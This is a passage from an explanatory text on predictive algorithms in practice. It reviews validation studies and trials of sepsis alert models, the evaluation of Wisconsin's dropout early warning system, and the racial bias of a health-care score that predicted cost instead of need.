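Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 in four health systems that had retrained it in this way. The study covered 227,091 encounters, including both hospital stays and emergency visits. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis.

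| Health system | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | PPV | Flagged scores per true one, next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 |

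Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% in the same systems. Still, 74% to 87% of the patients version 2 flagged did not have sepsis. A higher AUC did not guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

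The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no complete blood count results. Wong and colleagues left them out because version 2 gives unreliable scores in that hour without those results. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If you count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there. Doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without an alert, but a hospital that wants earlier alerts would have to get blood tests done faster.

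The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 and 2,366 under the definition used for federal quality reporting. The AUC was higher for the federal definition (0.94 versus 0.89), but a smaller share of alerts were correct because there were fewer cases to find.

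### One score per stay or one every 15 minutes

A patient who stays five days gets about 480 scores, which researchers must combine into one measure of performance. Encounter-level evaluation gives each stay a single result, usually based on its highest score before sepsis begins. Prediction-level evaluation checks each score separately against whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as four hours.

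Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold once, on the first morning, and sepsis begins on the fifth day. Wong and colleagues' encounter-level method would count this as a success. Prediction-level scoring with a four-hour horizon would count the high score on the first morning as a false alarm and the 16 scores in the four hours before sepsis as misses.

The right time horizon for judging an alert depends on how the hospital uses it. A warning four days ahead may be valuable if the hospital wants a list of patients to watch closely. Wong and colleagues found that staff would need to check four to eight flagged scores to find one true one if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. But a nurse deciding whether to leave one patient to examine another needs to know about the next few hours, and staff would need to check 24 to 69 flagged scores if only sepsis within four hours counted.

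In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis model per patient and per prediction, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 with one result per stay and 0.62 with repeated predictions over an eight-hour horizon. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means about 24 false alerts for every true one.

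This gap is unusually large. Wong and colleagues found prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for eight. One reason may be that the Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Their result therefore excludes any accuracy the model gained by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis was most common. This seems fair for deciding whom to examine at a given hour, but it makes 0.62 hard to compare with the other figures.

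Mixing different kinds of patients can also raise the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Most of these patients were at low risk, so the model could easily rank them below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the encounter-level AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The model is therefore less accurate for the admitted patients whom ward staff look after.

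### A ward's alerts in one day

Tuttle and colleagues found that after a patient's first two hours in hospital, 1.7% to 2.9% of scores reached a threshold of 25. A hypothetical ward of 30 patients, each scored 96 times a day, produces 2,880 scores a day. If 2.5% of them reach the threshold and each of those triggers an alert, staff get 72 alerts a day, or one every 20 minutes. At a positive predictive value of 4%, about three of these alerts come within eight hours of sepsis, and all three may be for the same patient. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend 12 hours a day checking them.

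A patient's high scores tend to come in runs, so hospitals often silence further alerts about that patient for some time after the first. If the 72 scores come from six patients who each stay above the threshold for three hours, silencing further alerts for eight hours leaves six alerts and one hour of work. Wong and colleagues found that such a rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

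Silencing can also suppress an alert that matters. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 8 am, a nurse finds nothing wrong, and sepsis begins at 5 pm. The first alert comes nine hours early, so it counts as false under an eight-hour horizon. The system then stays silent until 4 pm, which leaves at most one hour of warning. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Part of the drop may come from the calculation, since silencing removes the patients with the highest scores from the comparison. The nurse may also watch the patient more closely after the first alert, which the simulation could not capture.

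### Whether the alert comes in time

A doctor may already suspect sepsis when a correct alert arrives. Researchers measure lead time, the interval between the alert and either the formal onset of sepsis or the first sign that a clinician suspected it. The second interval matters more for treatment.

Version 2 is much better than version 1 at predicting sepsis before clinicians start testing for it or treating it. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Among the patients the model caught, its median lead over the clinician was 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours in Michigan, which had the longest lead and the lowest AUC. At Emory, over 70% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, where sepsis may be easier for the model to detect but doctors are also about to examine the patient.

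Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores recorded after clinicians ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They concluded that performance was not significantly lower before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion seems too generous if a lactate order means a doctor already suspects sepsis.

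An alert's lead time before the formal onset of sepsis can be especially misleading. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median alert at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before patients met that definition, so it might have come after the doctor had decided to treat. But clinicians reading about a case in a sepsis survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than they would be on a busy shift.

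Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, also requires a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed therefore counts as not having it. If the model flagged that patient and staff ignored the alert, researchers would record a false alarm, even though hospitals buy the software to catch such patients.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) comes from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors to fit it into clinical routines. When it raises an alert, a clinician evaluates the patient and records whether they suspect sepsis. This gives the clinician a definite next step and lets the hospital see whether anyone responded.

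*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the main study of the effects of TREWS, which followed 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose TREWS alert came before anyone started antibiotics, to avoid giving the system credit for cases that doctors were already treating. After adjustment for recorded differences in how ill patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

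If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 30 patients. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and they could see things that were not in the records. Suppose clear and confusing cases look equally ill in the records, but 12% of clear cases and 22% of confusing cases die however quickly anyone responds. If clear cases make up 80% of the promptly confirmed group and 50% of the other, mortality is 14% and 17% respectively. This difference in patients could therefore explain almost all of the 3.3-point difference in mortality, even if the alert saved no one. Wards with more staff might also confirm alerts sooner and give better care in general.

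The study also compared fast responses to TREWS alerts with slow ones, so every patient in both groups had an alert. A hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS needs to compare having it with not having it. A doctor who confirmed an alert within minutes might have spotted the sepsis just as quickly without it.

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, contrasts TREWS with Epic's model and suggests that involving clinicians from the start was a major reason TREWS had better results. This is plausible, but the two systems also differ, as Mirugwe notes, in their training data, target, setting and institutional support, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

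### What randomised trials have found

Comparing a hospital's sepsis mortality before and after it introduces alerts can also overstate their benefit. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's model. That study identified cases from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases. If a hospital used to record 100 cases a year with 20 deaths, and now records 50 additional mild cases with one death, its sepsis mortality falls from 20% to 14% even though no more patients survive than before.

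Randomisation avoids this if the method of finding cases is the same in both groups. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model in MetroHealth's emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists received the alerts for 285 patients with sepsis, while the software kept the alerts silent for another 313. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours without. Over the next four weeks, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 in the other group. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that differences in mortality and length of stay were not statistically significant.

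The model seems to have sped up treatment in Cleveland, even though its predictions before treatment in Michigan were no better than chance. Emergency patients may be easier to assess than ward patients, and telling the pharmacist may have helped even when the doctor already suspected sepsis. The trial can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the extra message. Its results cover only patients with sepsis, so they leave out the time staff spent on false alarms.

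Results from other trials are mixed. In a Thai hospital, alerts from a model with an AUC of 0.93 raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Doctors there were already quick, so even an accurate alert could save little time. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists one randomised study in which machine-learning monitoring shortened stays and lowered mortality, and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

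*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* gives a more favourable overall estimate, a 29% lower risk of death with alerts. But only six of its 36 studies were randomised. The calculation started from the results of the other 30, so any bias in them carries over into the estimate.

The largest trial, SCREEN, tested alerts based on qSOFA, a score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and used no machine learning. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switch from no alerts to alerts at different times, in random order. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that the trial covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals and that significantly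 fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on.

This trial is the strongest evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives on ordinary wards, and it used a rule that a nurse could work out at the bedside. Because the trial compared the rule with no screening, it doesn't show whether a more accurate model would have saved more patients. The result may also not carry over to American hospitals, many of which already use alerts based on similar simple criteria. An American trial, SEPTIC, is designed to test pop-up alerts of that kind in emergency and ward patients. These alerts are widely used, but it is unknown whether they improve care, according to Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*.

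## Dropout predictions in Wisconsin schools

A school that gets a warning about a 13-year-old has to wait more than four years to see whether the student finishes high school on time, while a hospital can find out within weeks whether patients do better with sepsis alerts. Wisconsin had used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) for about a decade before Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) published the first large-scale evaluation of how such a system affects graduation, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They found that DEWS predicted graduation fairly well, but they could not establish whether it helped anyone to graduate.

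### Scores and colours

*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, published by the technology news outlet The Markup, traces the system to a budget fight. In 2011 the state's education department asked for $20 million for struggling districts. The governor instead cut nearly $800 million from public schools, and in 2012 the department began piloting DEWS as a cheaper way to narrow racial gaps in graduation.

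DEWS uses more than 40 facts for each student, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test scores, as well as race, disability and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches based on family income. Some describe the school, such as the average test scores of the student's year group. The department fits a new combination of decision trees for each grade every year, using the five most recent year groups whose graduation results are known.

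The score runs from 0 to 100 and is meant to be the student's percentage chance of graduating on time. It comes with a margin of error, usually about 3 points. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, students are high risk if their score plus the margin is below 78.5, and low risk if their score minus the margin is above 78.5. The rest are moderate risk. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students, each labeled green, yellow or red.

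Principals, counsellors and other staff decided what to do with the list. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction expected them to match the help to the problem, for example by using a proven attendance programme for a high-risk student who often missed school. About two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, and larger and poorer districts did so more often.

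### How well the labels predicted graduation

Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 students against what happened later. The AUC was 0.80. The share of students with each label and their graduation rates imply roughly the following:

| Label | Students per 1,000 | Graduated on time | Did not, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (green) | 830 | nearly 97% | 25 |
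| Moderate risk (yellow) | 60 | 83% | 10 |
| High risk (red) | 110 | just under 70% | 33 |

Students labeled red were therefore about ten times as likely as students labeled green to fail to graduate on time. But the green group was so large that it contained more than a third of the students who did not graduate on time.

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. The table gives a similar figure, but "wrong" is a little unfair because the cut-off is a 78.5% chance of graduating. Even a perfectly calibrated system would give red labels to many students who go on to graduate. A teacher who sees a name in red could easily miss this.

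The scores were also too pessimistic. The department told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students, 60% of whom had graduated on time. But about 80% of non-White students with scores near 60 graduated on time, as did about 80% of White students with scores near 35. Perdomo and colleagues consider the pessimism harmless overall, because students with higher scores still graduated more often. It matters when schools compare students from different groups, since a White student would appear to be at higher risk than a non-White student with the same real risk.

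The Markup found that wrong predictions were more common for Black and Hispanic students. This can be true even if each score exaggerates their risk less than it does for other students. If many more of them have low scores, more of those who would graduate anyway get a red label.

### Risk and benefit

In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the department said that DEWS used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". That requires knowing more than a student's risk:

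risk = P(does not graduate | no extra help)

benefit = P(graduates | extra help) − P(graduates | no extra help)

DEWS estimates something close to a student's chance of graduating without extra help, but not how much help would raise that chance. Suppose tutoring would raise one student's chance of graduating from 40% to 42% and another's from 75% to 85%. A school that ranks by risk would tutor the first student, although tutoring the second would raise the expected number of graduates five times as much. The school might still choose the first student because it thinks the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, but the score can't determine whether that value judgement is right. Staff can also try to judge the benefit themselves, as child protection workers did in one trial when they considered more than the risk score.

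Effective help also makes predictions look less accurate. If every student labeled high-risk got effective help and graduated, every one of those labels would appear wrong. Perdomo and colleagues say a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy". The system's accuracy after years of use therefore can't show that it worked. Finding out requires comparing similar students with different labels.

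### Students on either side of the cut-off

A student whose score plus margin is 78.4 gets a red label, and a practically identical student at 78.6 gets a yellow one. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that used the system. Students on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to change a label. If the students with red labels graduated more often, the label would be the likely reason.

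This method is called a regression discontinuity design. Because graduation rates rise with the score anyway, the researchers fitted a separate straight line on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines where they meet it:

Y = a + τH + b(u − 78.5) + cH(u − 78.5).

Here Y is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 otherwise, u is the score plus the margin, and H is 1 for a red label and 0 for a yellow one. The slopes b and c account for the ordinary effect of a higher score, and τ is the effect of the label.

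The estimate of τ was a rise of about 5 percentage points in on-time graduation (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). The estimated effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was a rise of 2 points (−3 to 7). These results show neither that the labels helped nor that they had no effect. A true effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rate between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. If every student with a red label gained that much, about five more students in every 1,000 would graduate on time.

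People often describe the result as more negative than it is. The Markup's summary says the researchers found "no effect" on high-risk students. The abstract of the 2023 version said there was "no evidence" of improved graduation rates, which is easy to misread as evidence of no improvement. In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues say that DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but that they can't reliably rule out that it had no benefit.

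The estimate is also rather unstable, falling to 2.4 points if you include all students within two points of the cut-off and rising to 5.7 if you include only those within half a point. The width of the interval suggests that a study would need roughly four times as many students near the cut-off to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points.

Even a precise estimate would apply only to students near the cut-off, and not to a student with a score of 40, for example. If staff paid attention to the scores and ignored the colours, students just on either side of the cut-off would have got the same help, and the estimate would show no effect even if the system had helped them all.

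Predictions combined with a specific programme of help have done better elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole advising programme, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

### What school staff knew about the scores

The labels may have had little effect, partly because many staff barely understood them. Principals, superintendents and other educators told The Markup that they had received little training. Sara Croney, the superintendent of one district, said of the state, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The department's guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and eligibility for cheaper lunches were among the inputs. In the district of Cudahy, counsellors were "excited about this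 resource", but the superintendent changed her mind about it after reading The Markup's findings.

Schools could also use the labels for purposes other than extra help. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. Students who spoke to The Markup found the labels stigmatising. These accounts illustrate possible problems but don't establish how common they were. The Markup's informal survey covered 80 of more than 400 districts, and 38% of those surveyed said they used the predictions.

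The department's spokesperson said the analysis was not racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". Using race also raises a legal problem. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Markup (2023) that a government's use of race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts is such an interest, but it is hard to justify using race on that basis in a system that hasn't been shown to prevent them.

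Mia Townsend, a former Milwaukee student, suggested in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the state use the predictions to improve conditions in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. Perdomo and colleagues argue for something similar on statistical grounds.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that some form of help raises a student's chance of graduating on time by 5 points. It can do this only for students whose chance is at most 95%, since nobody's chance can exceed 100%.
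2. Schools can help 11% of students, the share with a red label.
3. One model ranks students using all the available facts, and another uses only facts about their schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. In a test on about 40,000 students, 61% of the 11% rated riskiest by the first model graduated on time, compared with 68% for the second.
4. Both figures are far below 95%, so the help has its full effect in either group. Among 4,400 students, it produces about 220 more graduates whichever model chooses them.

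The result depends on the assumption that everyone below 95% gains the same amount. If the help instead prevented one in eight failures, individual targeting would produce about 215 more graduates and school targeting about 176, because individual targeting reaches more students who would otherwise fail. School targeting could also do better, since the students it chose had better attendance and test scores and may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. Nobody has measured which group gains more from help in Wisconsin.

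Facts about individual students improved the predictions, raising the AUC by about 0.08. The 2023 abstract nonetheless called outcomes within a school "essentially independent of individual student performance", which seems too strong, and the 2025 abstract drops the phrase. The narrower claim that the extra accuracy may not produce more graduates at this budget is more convincing.

Choosing students by school can miss struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were outside the school-based high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students' schools have more resources and fewer students who need help. School-based targeting also requires less personal data, is easier to understand, and allows help that can't be given to one student at a time, such as smaller classes.

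The researchers limit their conclusion to places where inequality between schools largely determines who graduates. Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools have graduation rates close to 70% and account for 10% of all its students who leave without a diploma. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which targeting individuals works better than targeting units (here, schools) only if the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. If schools are alike, you learn little from knowing which one a student attends. A large budget also pays for help beyond the worst schools, in ones where only some students need it. The paper also notes that some critics object to basing decisions on individual predictions at all, partly because such systems often fail by their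 own standards.

### Better predictions or more places

The department adopted DEWS after failing to get money for struggling districts. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, offer a way to compare these two uses of money. They measure a programme by the share of people in need whom it finds, and define

prediction-access ratio = gain from a little more capacity / gain from slightly better prediction.

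For example, if extra capacity costs three times as much as better prediction, it is the better investment only when this ratio is above three.

One test of the idea used German records in which about 15% of jobseekers, or 150 in every 1,000, stayed unemployed for more than a year. With 100 places per 1,000 jobseekers, the model finds 42 of those 150 people, and with 250 places it finds 84. A perfect model would find 100 with 100 places, but this one explained just 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical of such predictions. If a realistic improvement would find 52 people instead of 42 with 100 places, about 36 extra places would do as much, because the current model finds one more person for every 3.6 places added. The agency should pay for the better model only if it costs less than those places.

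In their theoretical model, better prediction helps most when existing predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation. In between, where most programmes operate, adding capacity usually helps more until there are enough places for everyone in need. The comparison is between one extra percentage point of capacity and one extra point of variation explained, which may cost very different amounts. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) extends the comparison to other programme design choices.

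Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also assume that flagging someone who doesn't need help does no harm, and that finding the people who need it counts as success. Neither assumption fits Wisconsin very well, because a red label may discourage a student, and finding students achieves little if the school has no effective help to offer. Perdomo and colleagues think the lack of effective help is the main obstacle to raising graduation rates.

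Waiting can make predictions more accurate, but Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* that the people at greatest risk tend to leave first. If 20 students each have a 50% chance of dropping out this year, a school that waits a year to identify them perfectly will on average find only ten still there. A rough prediction that identifies 12 of them now would reach more. The students who remain are also more alike, so they can become harder to rank even as the school learns more about each of them.

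In Shirali and colleagues' model, larger budgets and greater inequality favour acting earlier. This partly supports scoring students in middle school, if the help works. Shirali and colleagues do not recommend early or late action for any particular programme, and their clearest results assume that help always prevents failure.

### The pause

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that the scores would be unavailable from 12 October 2023. It said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention the evaluation or the criticism over race. In August 2026 the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the system's future and that schools should use local data in the meantime. Students who were in eighth grade when the pause began are due to graduate in 2028, so it is too early to tell whether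 losing the scores has affected their graduation rate.

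## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of need

Large American health systems and insurers use a commercial score to choose patients for extra care. They wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted whose care would cost the most. DEWS's target was closer to its users' goal, since Wisconsin's schools wanted students to graduate and DEWS predicted graduation.

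The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, with data from a large academic hospital.

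The software scored each patient using data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. If a patient scored at or above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. For those between the 55th and 97th, it asked the patient's own doctor to consider enrolment.

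### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, based on laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

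The reason was that hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

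### Two patients with the same need

Suppose a White patient and a Black patient have the same five chronic conditions, equally severe. The White patient sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year. The Black patient can't take as much time off work for appointments and will cost $10,200. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $11,000.

A crude model that uses only diagnoses predicts costs of $11,100 for both patients. It is wrong by $900 each time, but both patients get a place. A better model that also uses last year's spending predicts both costs exactly, but it makes the ranking less fair, because only the White patient now gets a place. If each further condition adds $1,000 to a patient's costs, the Black patient would have to develop a sixth condition to qualify.

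Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when this happens. Let X be the facts already in a model and Z a fact someone proposes to add. If the model is linear in Z, adding Z improves its predictions of cost but worsens them as predictions of need whenever

E[Cov(need, Z | X)] is zero, or has the opposite sign to E[Cov(cost, Z | X)].

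In the example, Z is last year's spending. It helps predict next year's spending but not need, because the two patients are equally sick. Real spending records may be more useful for predicting need, since they can reflect how severe an illness is when the diagnosis code doesn't.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 facts about each patient and the other using 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

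### Tests that the score passed

Accuracy tests compare predictions with the recorded target, so they can't show that the target is wrong. Let R be the score, C next year's cost and H the number of active chronic conditions. The usual check for bias in calibration asks whether

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White],

and the score very nearly passed. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The hospital's goal called for a different check:

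E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White].

A score can't pass both tests if Black patients cost less at the same level of health, so improving the cost predictions could not remove the bias. As with the asthma error in the pneumonia models, testing the score at another hospital would not have exposed the bias if Black patients there also received less care.

Other common checks would also have missed the problem. Race was not an input. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off but about 12% of the sample, so anyone comparing these shares might have concluded that the score favoured them. But Black patients were sicker on average, so a fair ranking by need would have selected more of them.

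An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that such faults persist because accuracy is defined narrowly, as a match between the prediction and the recorded label. The industry had adopted this definition. The Society of Actuaries, for example, compared ten widely used scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

### Comparing a score with the goal

To find a wrong target, somebody has to state what the score is for and find data about that. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, set out a procedure:

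1. Write down the decision the score informs and what an ideal score would predict.
2. Find out what the model was actually trained to predict.
3. Sort people into bands by score, and plot the average of some measure of the goal in each band, separately for each group.
4. Repeat this with several other measures, and compare the groups statistically at the threshold where the decision changes.

Several measures of health are necessary because each has faults. A patient must see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so counting diagnoses misses illness in people who have trouble getting care. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health is larger than the measured gap of one condition. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they too cover only people who come in for care.

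*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical models before use, sets stricter conditions for choosing a measure of need. The measure must not depend on the model's target or on the facts used to construct that target. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, not of how much care people use. It must also come from outside the data that feed the model. If developers repair a model by retraining it to predict chronic conditions, they can no longer use the number of chronic conditions as an independent check, and something like blood pressure would be better.

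*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in September 2025, tests a method for comparing possible targets using little data. With data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, the method could identify which of three targets produced the least bias. This could make it easier to check targets for bias, but the method can only choose among targets that someone has proposed.

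The *Playbook*, which draws on work with dozens of organisations, reports that bias comes far more often from predicting the wrong target than from predicting the right one poorly. Emergency departments triage patients partly by how many resources they are likely to use, which varies with race and insurance as well as urgency. Clinics predict missed appointments without separating patients who chose not to come from those who had no way to get there. Outside medicine, some child protection agencies have predicted foster-care placement when their concern was maltreatment.

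### Changing the target

The 2019 study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The procedure used the number of conditions patients actually had, which isn't available when a model makes its prediction, and it never brought in sicker White patients from below the cut-off. So 46.5% measures how unequal the scores were, and a hospital shouldn't expect to reach it by installing a better model.

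The retraining experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model rated riskiest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
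| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own target. Fitting the cost model to the hospital's own patients gave Black patients an even smaller share of places than the 17.7% they had under the commercial score. Predicting chronic conditions gave them nearly twice the share they had under the new cost model. The patients it selected also had about 40% more illness in total for the same number of places, so a hospital that aims to help the sickest patients loses nothing by switching.

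Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues' test gave no evidence that this difference was more than chance (p = 0.83), although they credit doctors with removing a small part of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

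As in Wisconsin, none of these models predicts who would gain most from the extra help. Health systems assume that the sickest patients would, but some of those patients may already be getting all the care that could help them.

### Whether cost is a legitimate goal

An insurer might reply that the score worked as intended. Insurers have to pay for care, and lower costs can mean lower premiums for everyone, including Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call predicting cost reasonable, since one aim of these programmes is to save money. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that predicted spending is useful for setting premiums and reserves but may be the wrong criterion for deciding who would benefit from additional care.

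The score's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, and it did that badly for Black patients, whether or not saving money is a good aim. Even if the purpose is to save money, total cost is a doubtful target, because an insurer saves nothing on an expensive patient if the programme can't prevent the expense. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mostly by preventing sudden deterioration that would put people in hospital, while spending more on things like primary care. An insurer that wanted to save money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead, which would also have raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%.

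Avoidable costs and chronic conditions still conflict as targets. A score trained to predict avoidable costs selects patients who account for 21.5% of those costs and 13.0% of chronic conditions, while one trained to predict chronic conditions selects patients who account for 18.2% and 14.8%. An insurer may prefer the first score, and a patient with several badly controlled illnesses may prefer the second. More data can't settle this, because they want different things from the programme. The *Playbook* describes one health plan that put such questions to a committee of providers, employers, policymakers and patients, which wrote a framework for buying and using algorithms. This at least gives patients a say in what the score is for, though a committee can still choose badly.

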